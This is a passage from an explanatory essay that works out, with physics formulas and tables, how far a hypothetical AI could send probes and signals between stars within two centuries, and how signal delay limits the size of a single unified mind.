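Hardware sent to another star uses up part of the two centuries on the journey, and its first report takes more time to come back. If the star is at distance r, the probe travels at speed v and its signal returns at the speed of light c, the total time is:

T = r/v + r/c

Solving for the distance gives the farthest star from which a report can arrive in time:

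r = T ÷ (1/v + 1/c)

Suppose the AI spends its first 50 years building industry at home, then launches probes at a fifth of light speed (0.2c). With 150 years left, the probes can report from up to 150 ÷ (5 + 1) = 25 light-years away. The table gives the range for other speeds. Beyond 25 light-years, it assumes stars are as common as they are nearby.

| Probe speed | Farthest report within 150 years | Stars within that distance |
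|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 1.5 light-years | 0 |
| 0.05c | 7 light-years | 4 |
| 0.1c | 14 light-years | about 40 |
| 0.2c | 25 light-years | about 260 |
| 0.5c | 50 light-years | about 2,100 |
| just under c | 75 light-years | about 7,000 |

Even with a perfect engine, a probe cannot travel more than 75 light-years and report back in time, because its signal takes as long to return as the fastest possible probe takes to get there.

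To reach the nearest star, 4.25 light-years away, and send a signal back within 200 years, a probe would have to travel at about 0.022c, or 6,500 km per second. Voyager 1 is leaving the solar system at 17 km per second, and at that speed it would take about 75,000 years to cover the distance. NASA's Parker Solar Probe set the spacecraft speed record of 192 km per second in December 2024, but that is still 34 times too slow, and the probe reaches it only briefly, as the Sun's gravity pulls it in.

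Breakthrough Starshot was the best-known attempt to do better. The investor Yuri Milner announced it in 2016 and pledged $100 million for research. The plan was to use a laser array of about 100 gigawatts to accelerate thin sails, each carrying a probe of about a gram, to 0.2c within minutes. The probes would have flown past the nearest stars without stopping. *Scientific American* reported in 2025 that the project was on hold and had spent only a small part of the money.

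### The weight of a mind

Starshot could plan for such a high speed because its probes weighed almost nothing. The energy of a moving probe of mass m is:

energy = (γ − 1) × m × c², where γ = 1 ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

At 0.2c, a probe's kinetic energy is about 0.0206 times its rest energy. That is about 1.9 × 10^12 J for a one-gram probe and 1.9 × 10^20 J for a 100-tonne one, the latter being as much energy as humanity now uses in about three and a half months. Launching either probe would take more, because any real launcher would waste some energy.

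A probe that can think like a person might well weigh 100 tonnes. According to Centauri Dreams, Hein and Baxter assume that matching a human brain takes 10^20 operations per second and that computers in 2050 will manage 2.5 × 10^15 per kilogram, so the computer would weigh 40 tonnes. They put the likely range at dozens of tonnes to a hundred, plus 100 tonnes of radiators and 100 tonnes of solar cells. The AI would be switched off between stars, where there is no sunlight to run it.

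These masses depend on an uncertain estimate of how much computing the brain does. Kurzweil's total for all human brains implies roughly 10^16 calculations per second per brain, which would reduce the computer's mass to a few kilograms. Hein and Baxter think a payload of about one kilogram is conceivable by 2090 if computers keep improving. But a superintelligence would presumably need more computing than a single brain does.

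Payloads may get lighter, which is also a reason to delay the launch. A probe that leaves today at 0.05c reaches the nearest star in 85 years. One that travels at 0.1c takes about 42 years, so it can leave four decades later and still arrive first. However, the AI would never launch a probe if it kept waiting for a better one.

Another option is to send the mind as stored data and build a computer for it at the destination. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a diamond made from two kinds of carbon atom could hold 5 × 10^22 bits per gram, and researchers have already stored data in DNA at 6 × 10^20 bits per gram. At either density, the 10^13 bits of a trillion-parameter language model would fit in far less than a millionth of a gram. Nearly all of the probe's mass would be the equipment that reads the data, mines raw materials and builds the computer.

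Armstrong and Sandberg assume that this equipment, including a small AI to control it, could weigh as little as 30 grams. Their model is the acorn, which can weigh only a gram but grows into a tree that makes more acorns. They admit that a probe would land somewhere much less hospitable, probably on an asteroid, but expect better technology to make up for this. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, based on a self-copying probe that the researcher Robert Freitas designed in 1980. If the probes use fusion rockets for braking, launching them to every reachable galaxy takes six hours of the Sun's output with 30-gram payloads and 11,400 years of it with 500-tonne payloads.

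### Braking and dust

At 0.2c, a probe covers the distance from the Earth to the Sun in about 42 minutes. It can take pictures on the way past, but to build anything it has to stop. If it brakes with a rocket, most of what leaves home has to be fuel:

mass at launch ÷ mass on arrival = e^(artanh(v/c) ÷ u)

Here u is the rocket's effective exhaust speed as a fraction of light speed, and artanh(0.2) is about 0.203. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate u at 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.084 for fusion and 0.57 for antimatter. A 100-tonne payload braking from 0.2c would need a launch mass of about 16,500 tonnes with fission, 1,100 tonnes with fusion or 140 tonnes with antimatter. Accelerating the fusion version to 0.2c would take about 2 × 10^21 J, more than three years of humanity's present energy use.

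Nobody has built any of these engines. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that their fission rocket, which gets 90 per cent of the energy that theory allows, may be the least conservative part of their design. They also assume that the reactor and everything else apart from fuel make up only 5 per cent of the rocket, whatever its size. For a 30-gram payload braking with fusion from 0.2c, that leaves about 15 grams for a fusion reactor. A magnetic sail, which brakes by pushing against the surrounding magnetic field, would avoid carrying fuel, but they leave it out of their calculations because it is more speculative.

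Dust could destroy a probe before it arrives. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that one can survive an impact of 800,000 J, about the energy of a grenade. At 0.2c, a grain of 0.4 millionths of a gram, roughly as wide as a human hair, hits that hard. If a probe has a front area A and travels a distance d through ρ dangerous grains per unit of volume, the number of probes needed for one to arrive is, on average:

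probes needed = e^(d × A × ρ)

The exponent is the number of dangerous impacts to expect on the way. If a probe with a frontal area of one square centimetre can expect 0.001 of them, almost every such probe gets through. On the same route, an unshielded craft with a frontal area of one square metre can expect ten, and only about one in 22,000 would survive. A large craft can carry a shield, but the shield adds mass that the craft has to accelerate and stop.

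### Building on arrival

After landing, the probe still needs time to build something useful. If this takes b years and the new installation then reports home, the range becomes:

r = (T − b) ÷ (1/v + 1/c)

With 150 years left and a speed of 0.2c, spending 50 years on building cuts the range from 25 light-years to about 17. Roughly 80 stars lie within that distance. Freitas's self-copying probe would need 500 years to make one copy, mostly because it would gather fuel slowly. At that pace, no probe could finish a copy within two centuries, even at the nearest star.

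Armstrong and Sandberg favour sending a probe straight to each target. Discussions of self-replicating probes often have them spread in short hops, with each new colony launching the next wave, but every hop adds years of braking and building, which two centuries leave little time for. Sending a 1,100-tonne craft at 0.2c to each of the 260 stars within 25 light-years would take at least 5 × 10^23 J. That is about 850 years of humanity's present energy use, but a complete Dyson swarm would collect it in a few thousandths of a second. It therefore makes sense to build the swarm before launching the heavy probes, as in Kurzweil's forecast, although the years spent building it leave fewer for travel.

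### The limit on growth between stars

Growth at home can be exponential because each new collector helps to build more. Between stars, growth also depends on how much space the probes have had time to cross. The nearby region contains about 0.004 stars per cubic light-year, so the number of stars within r light-years is roughly:

number of stars ≈ 0.017 × r³

The radius an AI can reach grows by at most one light-year per year, so the number of stars within reach can grow no faster than the cube of time, however good the technology is.

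Within 200 years, probes could travel at most 100 light-years and report back, and only if they left immediately, flew at almost the speed of light and reported as soon as they arrived. About 17,000 stars lie within that distance. If they were all as bright as the Sun, they would add about 14 doublings to the 44 available at home. The actual gain is smaller because most stars are dim. Lacki gives the example of a red dwarf, the most common kind of star, that emits a thousandth of the Sun's light. A few bright stars, such as Sirius, which is about 25 times as bright as the Sun, make up for some of this. At an average of half the Sun's output, the 17,000 stars would add 13 doublings, and at a tenth, fewer than 11. The 260 stars within range of the 0.2c probes would add eight at most.

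Each doubling also takes longer than the one before. To double the number of stars within reach, the distance r has to increase by 26 per cent. If probes left at almost the speed of light, the number of stars they had reached would double between year 100 and year 126, and again by year 159. A thousand years after launch, the next doubling would take 260 years.

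## Sending information between stars

Hardware at another star can be part of the same mind only if it exchanges data with the rest, and that data can't travel faster than light.

### Why no signal outruns light

Everyone who measures the speed of light in empty space gets the same result, however fast they are moving. As Einstein showed in 1905, it follows that people in relative motion disagree about how much time passes between two distant events. If one observer measures a time Δt and a distance Δx between the events, another observer, moving at speed v along the line between them, measures:

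Δt′ = γ × (Δt − v × Δx ÷ c²), where γ = 1 ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

Suppose a signal could reach the nearest star at ten times light speed. By Earth's clocks it would cover the 4.25 light-years in 0.425 years. An astronaut who flies past the star at half light speed, heading away from Earth, would measure:

Δt′ = 1.155 × (0.425 − 0.5 × 4.25) ≈ −1.96 years

The minus sign means that, for her, the signal arrives before it leaves. If she replies at ten times light speed by her own measurements, her answer reaches Earth about 16 months before anyone there sends the question. People on Earth could then decide not to send it, which is a contradiction. At light speed or below, Δt′ is never negative, so every observer agrees that the signal left before it arrived.

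A faster-than-light signal could avoid the contradiction if it worked only relative to one special state of motion. The laws of physics would then differ from one observer to another, and no experiment has found any sign of that. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy measured neutrinos from Switzerland that seemed to arrive 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would have. The team later traced the result to a badly connected optical fibre.

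### Entanglement

According to the no-communication theorem of quantum mechanics, entanglement cannot be used to send information faster than light, even though measurements on two entangled particles can match however far apart the particles are. Kurzweil also rejected the idea, because the measurement results are random.

Suppose Earth and a distant star each hold one photon of an entangled pair. If both sides measure polarisation (the direction in which the light vibrates) along the same axis, they always get the same answer, but the answer itself is random. Earth tries to send a "1" by measuring along the vertical and horizontal axes, or a "0" by measuring along the two diagonals. The star then tests its own photon with a filter at an angle θ. If Earth chose vertical and horizontal, the star's photon is vertical half the time and horizontal the other half:

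chance of passing the filter = ½ cos²θ + ½ sin²θ = ½

If Earth chose the diagonals:

chance of passing the filter = ½ cos²(θ − 45°) + ½ sin²(θ − 45°) = ½

The receiver at the star gets the same 50/50 results whether or not Earth measures its photon. The no-communication theorem extends this result to every entangled state and everything Earth could do to its own half. The two sides can see that their results match only by comparing records, which requires an ordinary signal. Quantum mechanics also doesn't allow exact copies of an unknown state, so the receiver can't get around the problem by copying its photon many times and testing each copy differently.

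### Wormholes

Kurzweil put more hope in wormholes, tunnels that would connect distant regions of space. A signal inside one would travel no faster than light but would have a shorter distance to cover.

In 1988 the physicists Michael Morris and Kip Thorne worked out what would keep such a tunnel open. Light rays that converge as they enter have to spread out again as they leave. The gravity of ordinary matter does the opposite and pulls rays together, so the narrowest part of the tunnel needs matter with negative energy. In simple designs with a throat of radius r, the amount is roughly:

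negative mass ≈ r × c² ÷ G

G is the gravitational constant. For a radius of one metre, the mass is 1.3 × 10^27 kg, about 70 per cent of Jupiter's.

Negative energy appears in quantum physics in tiny amounts. Between two metal plates a thousandth of a millimetre apart, theory predicts an energy density of about −0.0004 J per cubic metre, and experimenters have measured the associated force. Quantum theory appears to limit how much negative energy can collect in one place and for how long.

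Some later wormhole designs need less of it. In 2018 Juan Maldacena, Alexey Milekhin and Fedor Popov described a traversable wormhole based on known kinds of physics, but going through it takes longer than going around. Nobody has proved that a faster one is impossible, but many physicists doubt that one could exist, partly because someone could turn it into a time machine, and Stephen Hawking conjectured that the laws of physics prevent time machines. An AI that had a wormhole would probably still have to carry one end to the other star at less than light speed.

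### How much light arrives

For bandwidth, engineers draw up a link budget, a calculation of how much of a signal reaches the receiver and how much data it can carry. Even a perfect laser beam spreads. If it leaves a mirror of diameter D at wavelength λ, its width after a distance L is about:

beam width ≈ λ × L ÷ D

With a wavelength of one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre, in the infrared) and a one-metre mirror, the beam is about 40 million km wide when it gets to the nearest star. A receiving mirror catches only a tiny part of it:

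received fraction = (transmitter area × receiver area) ÷ (wavelength × distance)²

Take a ten-metre receiving mirror, about the size of the largest single telescopes in use. The mirrors have areas of 0.785 and 78.5 square metres, and 4.25 light-years is 4.02 × 10^16 m:

received fraction = (0.785 × 78.5) ÷ (10^-6 × 4.02 × 10^16)² ≈ 3.8 × 10^-20

A one-kilowatt laser at this wavelength emits 5 × 10^21 photons per second, so about 190 arrive each second, before equipment losses. *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (2026) gives a consistent figure of two photons per second for a ten-watt laser with the same mirrors.

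A language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits. If each photon carries one bit, sending the model at about 190 photons per second would take about 2,700 years. At a gigabit (a billion bits) per second, it would take 4.4 hours.

Closing that gap requires about five million times as many photons. Larger mirrors make this easier, because the amount of light received is proportional to the product of the two mirror areas. If both mirrors are ten times as wide, 10,000 times as much light arrives.

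| Laser power | Transmitting mirror | Receiving mirror | Photons received per second | Time to send the model at one bit per photon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kW | 1 m | 10 m | 190 | 2,700 years |
| 1 kW | 10 m | 100 m | 1.9 million | 3 months |
| 1 MW | 10 m | 100 m | 1.9 billion | 2.3 hours |
| 1 MW | 10 m | 1 km | 190 billion | 83 seconds |

A megawatt is very little power for an AI with even a small part of a Dyson swarm, and the large mirror could be an array of smaller ones. The mirrors at the two ends can also differ in size. A huge mirror at home can both send and receive, so the first probe to arrive needs only a modest one. To reach gigabits per second, the AI mostly needs time to build mirrors.

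### How much each photon can carry

One bit per photon is a round number, and clever coding can beat it. In pulse-position modulation, the transmitter divides time into slots and sends one short, bright pulse in a slot of its choice. With 1,024 slots to choose from, the position of the pulse carries ten bits, because 2^10 = 1,024. Lubin, Messerschmitt and Morrison (2018), in *Interstellar Mission Communications Low Background Regime*, give the limit for this kind of link when stray light is negligible:

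bits per photon < log₂(peak power ÷ average power)

Sending the model with the one-kilowatt laser at ten bits per photon would take 270 years. The laser would need a peak power of about a megawatt, and each additional bit per photon would double that.

Stray light makes the signal harder to detect, because the transmitter is probably close to a star whose light reaches the same telescope. Lubin and colleagues estimate that, for their probe at Proxima Centauri (the nearest star to the Sun), the receiver would have to block all but one part in 810,000 of the starlight at a wavelength of one micrometre. At 0.4 micrometres, it could let through one part in 1,300, because Proxima is a cool, red star that gives off little blue light. A narrow colour filter helps at any wavelength.

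The mathematician Claude Shannon found the general limit in 1948. If a link has a frequency range W, signal power S and noise power N, the most data it can carry reliably is:

capacity = W × log₂(1 + S ÷ N)

A mode of light is roughly one time slot in one frequency channel, and a frequency range of W hertz provides about W modes each second. A receiver that measures the light wave itself, instead of counting photons, adds noise equivalent to about one photon per mode. With such a receiver and a range of one gigahertz (10^9 Hz), a signal of 190 photons per second has only one photon for every five million modes. The signal is so weak compared with the noise that doubling its power doubles the capacity.

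With the strongest link in the table, each mode holds 190 photons, and capacity is 10^9 × log₂(191), or about 7.6 gigabits per second. Doubling the power raises this only to 8.6, because the extra photons go into the same modes and each doubling adds just one bit per mode. Doubling the frequency range at the same power raises capacity to about 13.2. To get one bit from each of the 190 billion photons, the link needs a range of about 190 gigahertz. That is less than a thousandth of the frequency of light at one micrometre, 3 × 10^14 Hz, so engineers have plenty of room to widen the range.

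### What real links have managed

NASA's Psyche spacecraft, launched in 2023 towards an asteroid, carried the Deep Space Optical Communications experiment, the longest-range test of laser communication so far. JPL, the laboratory that ran it, reports in *NASA's Deep Space Communications Demo Exceeds Project Expectations* (2025) that the experiment sent video at its maximum rate of 267 megabits per second from 31 million km away. JPL also reports a signal from 494 million km and a total of 13.6 terabits received over two years. NASA said one aim was to show that the data rate falls with the square of the distance, as the link budget predicts.

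The table extrapolates each measured rate to 4.25 light-years using the same rule. It doesn't include noise, which would probably overwhelm signals this weak.

| Link | Distance | Measured rate | Same equipment at 4.25 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psyche laser, December 2023 | 31 million km | 267 megabits per second | One bit every 1.8 hours |
| Psyche laser, June 2024 | 390 million km | 6.25 megabits per second | One bit every half hour |
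| New Horizons radio, from Pluto | 4.8 billion km | 1 to 2 kilobits per second | One bit every 10 to 20 hours |
| Voyager 1 radio | 25.9 billion km | 160 bits per second | One bit every 4 hours |

The first Psyche result looks worse than the second because the equipment could not exceed 267 megabits per second, even though there was enough light for a higher rate. The June figures also provide a check on the assumption of one bit per photon. The spacecraft had a four-watt laser and a 22-centimetre mirror, and the receiving telescope at Palomar in California is 5.1 metres wide. According to the link-budget formula, about 67 million photons should have arrived each second, or nearly 11 per bit. At that efficiency, the one-kilowatt link to the nearest star would carry about 18 bits per second.

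Voyager 1 is the most distant working transmitter. NASA says it normally sends data at 160 bits per second and receives commands at 16 bits per second. According to NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?*, the probe was due to be one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026, after 49 years of flight. AP's *NASA's Voyager 1 phones home from an awe-inspiring one light-day away* reports that controllers received its signal the next day, 24 hours after the probe sent it.

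Voyager 1 had stopped sending data by the time it reached one light-day from Earth. NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) reports that the team learned on 14 November that the probe was no longer sending scientific and engineering data. *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that its carrier signal still reached Earth and that the fault remained on 27 November. Engineers fixed a similar fault in 2024, but it took them about seven months. They must now wait two days to see the result of each command.

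### Small probes and large receivers

Most design studies concern a tiny probe that flies past Proxima and sends back data. Lubin and colleagues consider a wafer with a ten-milliwatt laser and a ten-centimetre mirror. To receive one bit per second from it, Earth would need a mirror 2.3 km wide if each photon carried one bit, or 720 m wide if each carried ten. At one bit per second, a million-bit image would take 11.6 days to send.

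A heavier probe flies more slowly but has room for a stronger laser and a larger mirror. In the same study, multiplying the mass by 100 makes the journey 3.2 times as long and the data rate 10,000 times as high. The first data arrive after 71 years instead of 25.5. Each probe's signal keeps fading as the probe flies away, which limits the total data it can send home, however long we listen. The limit is 19.8 terabits for the heavier probe, in principle enough for a trillion-parameter model, and 546 megabits for the wafer, enough for a few hundred pictures.

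Hippke (2017), in *Interstellar communication. I. Maximized data rate for lightweight space-probes*, calculates that the Extremely Large Telescope, an existing 39-metre telescope project in Chile, could receive on the order of one bit per second per watt of transmitted power from a one-metre transmitter at Alpha Centauri. The calculation accounts for light lost in space and in the air, and requires the telescope to dim the star's light by a factor of a billion. He finds that the best wavelengths are 0.3 to 0.4 micrometres, shorter than in the one-kilowatt example.

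A more recent design, described in *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026), uses a swarm of probes. Each probe devotes four milliwatts to its laser and emits the energy in pulses a billionth of a second long. The main swarm would return 0.9 kilobits per second, or 3.38 gigabytes a year. That is about as much as New Horizons sent back from Pluto, but sending the trillion-parameter model would still take nearly 600 years. The study assumes that each photon carries only about a quarter of a bit and calls this conservative, since the laboratory record is 14.5 bits per photon.

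None of this equipment exists yet. *Technological Challenges in Low-mass Interstellar Probe Communication* (Messerschmitt, Lubin and Morrison, 2020) finds no fundamental physical limit that prevents such links, but concludes that available technology falls significantly short in several areas, including electrical power, accurate pointing, detectors that almost never fire by mistake, and handling changes in wavelength when the probe's speed is uncertain. An installation that has stopped at the star and built a power station would have fewer of these problems than a wafer, so these studies are a pessimistic guide to what a settled machine could send.

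### Relays at the Sun's gravitational focus

The Sun's gravity bends passing light and can act as a lens. Rays that graze its surface meet at a distance of:

focal distance = R² × c² ÷ (4 × G × M) ≈ 550 AU

R is the Sun's radius and M its mass. Beyond that point, a telescope exactly opposite a star sees the star's light as a thin ring around the Sun. The telescope's effective collecting area is roughly:

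effective area ≈ π × R × telescope diameter

For a one-metre telescope this is 2.2 billion square metres, the area of an ordinary mirror 53 km wide. In the one-kilowatt example, it would catch about five billion photons per second instead of 190.

The Sun is also very bright, and its outer atmosphere, the corona, shines where the ring appears. For years it was unclear whether this light would drown out the signal. Hippke's second paper, *Interstellar communication. II. Application to the solar gravitational lens* (2017), argues that communication through the lens is practical despite this noise.

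A gravitational lens can help the sender too. According to *Stellar Gravitational Lens Engineering for Interstellar Communication and Artifact SETI* (2021), a small probe could use the lens of the star it has reached to send messages home with a modest radio transmitter. Together, the lens and antenna could make the signal almost 10^12 times stronger than if it were sent equally in all directions. That gain is large for radio, but a one-metre mirror can concentrate the light of a one-micrometre laser about 10^13 times without a lens.

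*Engineering an Interstellar Communications Network by Deploying Relay Probes* (2022) is more doubtful about using the Sun as a gravitational lens. The planets' gravity moves the Sun by about a million kilometres over several years, and a relay has to follow this motion to stay in focus. Over thousands of years it would travel billions of kilometres and use up propellant. Each relay also serves only one star, because it has to sit on the opposite side of the Sun from that star.

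Distance is a smaller obstacle. A craft at Voyager 1's speed would need about 150 years to travel 550 AU, but one at a hundredth of light speed would need less than a year. *Interstellar communication network. II. Deep space nodes with gravitational lensing* (2020) points out that anyone who can travel between stars can also reach the lens. The detour to the relay and back adds only about six days to a message that takes years.

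### Quantum links

An AI that runs on quantum computers might want to send quantum states as well as ordinary bits. Writing out the full state of 300 qubits (the quantum version of bits) could take more numbers than there are protons in the observable universe, far too many to send as ordinary data. Hippke (2021) argues in *Searching for interstellar quantum communications* that light can keep its quantum properties over interstellar distances.

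Boyle (2024), in *On Interstellar Quantum Communication and the Fermi Paradox*, shows that this isn't enough. An ordinary link works even if almost every photon misses. A one-way quantum link needs more than half of them to arrive. If it worked with half, a sender could give half the photons to one receiver and half to another, and both could recover the state. That would be a copy, which quantum mechanics forbids. The beam therefore has to fit almost entirely inside the receiving telescope:

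telescope diameter > 0.78 × √(wavelength × distance)

Communicating with Proxima using a receiver on the ground would require telescopes more than 100 km wide at both ends. Using X-rays would reduce this to about 2 km, but would require space telescopes of a kind nobody can build.

Boyle describes two ways to use smaller telescopes. Relays could refocus the beam along the way, but with 100-metre optics they would have to be about 30 million km apart, so more than a million would be needed. Alternatively, the sender can transmit one photon from each of many entangled pairs and keep the other. The receiver reports which photons arrived, and the sender uses the surviving pairs to transfer the state. The transfer is still limited to the speed of light, and for Proxima this exchange adds at least eight years, during which the receiver has to store the photons' fragile states.

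### Sending the data on a probe

A probe can also carry the data itself. At 0.2c it takes 21.25 years to reach the nearest star, 17 years longer than a laser signal. For a large enough message, the probe still finishes first. The two methods break even when:

message size = bandwidth × (distance ÷ probe speed − distance ÷ light speed)

With the 190-bit-per-second link, the break-even size is 10^11 bits, or about 13 gigabytes. The trillion-parameter model is 160 times larger, so it should go by probe, which would take 21 years instead of 2,700 by laser. At a gigabit per second, the break-even size rises to 5.4 × 10^17 bits, enough for more than 33,000 such models, and the laser is better for almost anything smaller.

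A probe also needs very little energy per bit. At 0.2c, the diamond memory that Armstrong and Sandberg describe has a kinetic energy of 4 × 10^-11 J per bit, while the one-kilowatt laser uses about 5 J per bit. Even if the engine, brakes and reading equipment made the probe a thousand times heavier than its memory, it would use less energy per bit than the strongest laser link in the table above.

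The probe's contents would be 21 years out of date when it arrived, so a sensible plan would be to put the archive on the first hardware and then send news and corrections by laser.

### Bandwidth and latency

For a message sent by laser to the nearest star, the total time is:

time = 4.25 years + message size ÷ bandwidth

For the trillion-parameter model, going from 190 bits per second to a gigabit per second cuts the transmission time from 2,700 years to 4.4 hours. Further improvements hardly matter. A link a thousand times faster would save another 4.4 hours, but the signal would still take 4.25 years to arrive, because more power and mirrors can increase bandwidth but can't reduce latency.

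The AI can hide some of the delay by sending data before anyone asks for it, which works for an archive or regular news. But the answer to a question nobody foresaw still takes at least eight and a half years, which limits how closely the distant parts can think together.

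## Signal delay and the size of a single mind

The faster the parts of a mind run, the more it costs them to wait for each other's signals. Anders Sandberg, who later worked on the plan to dismantle Mercury, proposed a way to measure this. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, uses the ratio:

S = length ÷ (signal speed × cycle time)

The cycle time is how long one part takes over a basic step, such as a neuron firing or a transistor switching. S is therefore the number of steps a part can take while a signal crosses the whole system. For the human brain, Sandberg assumed a length of 0.1 m, signals at 100 m per second and a cycle of a thousandth of a second:

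S = 0.1 ÷ (100 × 0.001) = 1

He put the ratio for 1999 processors at 0.001 to 0.01, so signal delay hardly slowed them, but he expected the problem to grow. His later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, gives a ratio of about 0.3 for a chip with a one-nanosecond cycle. He put the Internet at about 3, for a length of 1,000 km. Light takes 3.3 milliseconds to travel that far, so his figure implies a cycle of about one millisecond.

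A human mind acts as a whole over a few tenths of a second. Sandberg concluded that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend about 30,000 km before delays began to slow it down. That distance is more than twice the width of the Earth, and light covers it in a tenth of a second.

### Zeus and Uranos

Sandberg also sketched much larger computers. One of them, Zeus, is a nearly solid sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 km and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its processors switch in a trillionth of a second and are only 0.3 mm wide, so S is about 1 within a single processor. Light takes 0.03 seconds to travel the sphere's radius. The average distance between two points on the surface is a third longer than the radius, which makes S about 4 × 10^10 for the whole sphere.

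Most of Zeus is wiring. Each processor has about 100 links, and only one link in 100 goes to a distant part of the sphere, but these long links take up about 2,200 times as much space as the processors. The processors form a layer 1.35 km thick around an interior full of cables. In a larger sphere the long links would be longer, so wiring would take up an even greater share of the space.

Uranos is a Dyson swarm with a radius of 1 AU. Signals between its distant parts take an average of 660 seconds (11 minutes). The table compares these designs with a hypothetical mind with equally fast processors and parts at both the Sun and the nearest star.

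| System | Size | Typical delay | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10 cm long | 0.001 seconds | 1 |
| Zeus | 9,000 km in radius | 0.03 seconds | 4 × 10^10 |
| Uranos | 1 AU in radius | 11 minutes | 6.7 × 10^14 |
| Two-star mind | 4.25 light-years across | 4.25 years | 1.3 × 10^20 |

A small computer can also have a high S if its parts are fast enough. Sandberg's third design, Chronos, is a ball of nuclear matter with a radius of about 100 km. Its parts would switch so quickly that its S would be 3 × 10^20, higher than that of the two-star mind.

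Matrioshka brains would have longer delays than Uranos because their outer shells are so large. Schwitzgebel's blog post *Possible Psychology of a Matrioshka Brain* (2014) describes an outermost shell close to the temperature of interstellar space. Sandberg calculated that a single shell around the Sun could erase the most bits per second at a radius of 629 light-hours, or about 4,500 AU. He considered this far too large to be practical, partly because of the delay, which would be 52 days for a signal crossing the shell.

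### From a time limit to a size limit

A high S means long waits, but it doesn't settle whether the system is still one mind. For that we need a coherence window, the time within which the parts must exchange signals to count as one mind at one moment. Bennett (2026), in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, turns this window into a maximum size:

D ≤ κ × v × θ

D is the greatest distance between any two parts that contribute to the moment, v is the highest signal speed, and θ is the coherence window. The number κ (kappa) depends on which parts must exchange signals directly.

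Michael Timothy Bennett's proof is short. If two parts must exchange signals, a message has to go out and a reply has to come back within the window θ. At least one of the two trips must then take no more than θ ÷ 2, so the parts are at most v × θ ÷ 2 apart. If a message between the two most distant parts needs h such links, they are at most h times that distance apart:

D ≤ h × (v × θ ÷ 2), so κ = h ÷ 2

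In all-to-all exchange, every part communicates directly with every other, so h is 1 and κ is ½. In hub exchange, all signals go through a central part, so h is 2 and κ is 1. In Bennett's example, the window is 20 milliseconds and signals travel at 10 m per second, so the limit is 20 cm with a hub and 10 cm with all-to-all exchange. A human brain is about 15 cm across, so on these figures it could use a hub but not all-to-all exchange.

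Bennett also built a message-passing model that places 10 to 80 parts around a circle and adds a random delay to each message, averaging up to 2 per cent of the window. A moment counts as unified only if every required round trip finishes in time. As the circle grows, the chance of success stays close to 100 per cent and then drops sharply. It falls to 50 per cent when the circle reaches 86 to 100 per cent of v × θ with a hub, or 41 to 50 per cent of v × θ with all-to-all exchange. Random delays therefore make the maximum size slightly smaller. The model assumes the round-trip rule, so it can't be used to test whether minds obey it.

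The theorem allows chains to be much larger. Eleven parts in a line, each exchanging signals only with its neighbours, have h = 10 and κ = 5. The line can therefore be ten times as long as an all-to-all mind, but a signal may take five windows to travel between its ends. It is hard to see why the two ends should belong to the same moment if neither can affect the other within that moment.

Jonathon Sendall's condition avoids this problem. Sendall (2026), in *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness*, a revised version of a 2025 preprint, requires that:

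longest round trip between any two parts ≤ coherence window

Every pair of parts has to meet this condition, even if their signals pass through other parts. For signals at light speed, it gives the same maximum size as Bennett's formula with κ = ½. Sendall was mainly interested in black holes, where a signal can go in but no reply can come out. He points out that an ordinary network can fail in a similar way when replies arrive too late, even though all its parts still work. If smaller groups of parts still meet the condition separately, one unified system becomes several.

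Bennett's paper is also a preprint and has not been peer-reviewed, according to the site that hosts it. The mathematics in both papers is simple and sound, but it doesn't establish whether real minds have to meet these conditions.

### What the bounds assume

Bennett says his bound holds only if the ingredients of a conscious moment, such as a sight, a feeling and a thought, must all exist at the same instant and influence each other within the window. He calls this Chord, after notes played together. Under the alternative, Arpeggio, each ingredient only has to occur at some point during the window, and the bound doesn't apply.

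Bennett prefers Chord, partly because of experiments on people. When someone consciously sees a briefly shown image, distant areas of the brain synchronise for a moment, even though local activity can be just as strong when the person doesn't see it. In deep sleep, a magnetic pulse to the brain produces a strong local response that doesn't spread. Bennett accepts that these results don't prove Chord is necessary, because they come from human brains and a machine might achieve the same thing another way.

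His other argument is that almost anything would qualify under Arpeggio, because given enough time, the right ingredients could occur somewhere in a river, a galaxy or an old rock. Chord may exclude even computers small enough to pass the size test. An AI in a data centre tens of metres wide has microseconds of delay, but its chips work through the model in stages, so only some of its parts are active at once. By Bennett's standard, such an AI might not have a single unified moment even within one building.

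### Counting whole-mind cycles

For all-to-all exchange at light speed, a window of 0.1 seconds gives:

D ≤ ½ × (3 × 10^8) × 0.1 = 1.5 × 10^7 m, or 15,000 km

This limit is half of Sandberg's 30,000 km because it allows time for a reply. With a one-nanosecond cycle (a billionth of a second), the limit is 15 cm.

The same formula gives the time a mind of a given size needs for a whole-mind cycle, one complete exchange, out and back, among all its parts:

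whole-mind cycle = 2 × width ÷ speed of light

| Width of the mind | Whole-mind cycle | Complete cycles in 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 1 nanosecond | 6 × 10^18 |
| 15,000 km | 0.1 seconds | 63 billion |
| 2 AU (Uranos) | 33 minutes | 3.2 million |
| 60 AU (Neptune's orbit) | 17 hours | 105,000 |
| 1,258 light-hours (Sandberg's largest shell) | 105 days | about 700 |
| 4.25 light-years (the nearest star) | 8.5 years | 23 |
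| 100 light-years | 200 years | 1 |

These figures assume that all the hardware is in place from the start. On the earlier schedule, where the AI builds at home for 50 years and then launches a probe at 0.2c, the first hardware reaches the nearest star in year 71. That leaves 129 years, enough for about 15 cycles. If the probe then takes 50 years to build its computers, only nine cycles fit in the remaining time.

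If a mind occupies every star within 25 light-years of the Sun, it is 50 light-years across, and it takes a century for every part to signal every other part and receive a reply. A hub at the Sun could exchange signals with every part in 50 years.

### Running slower

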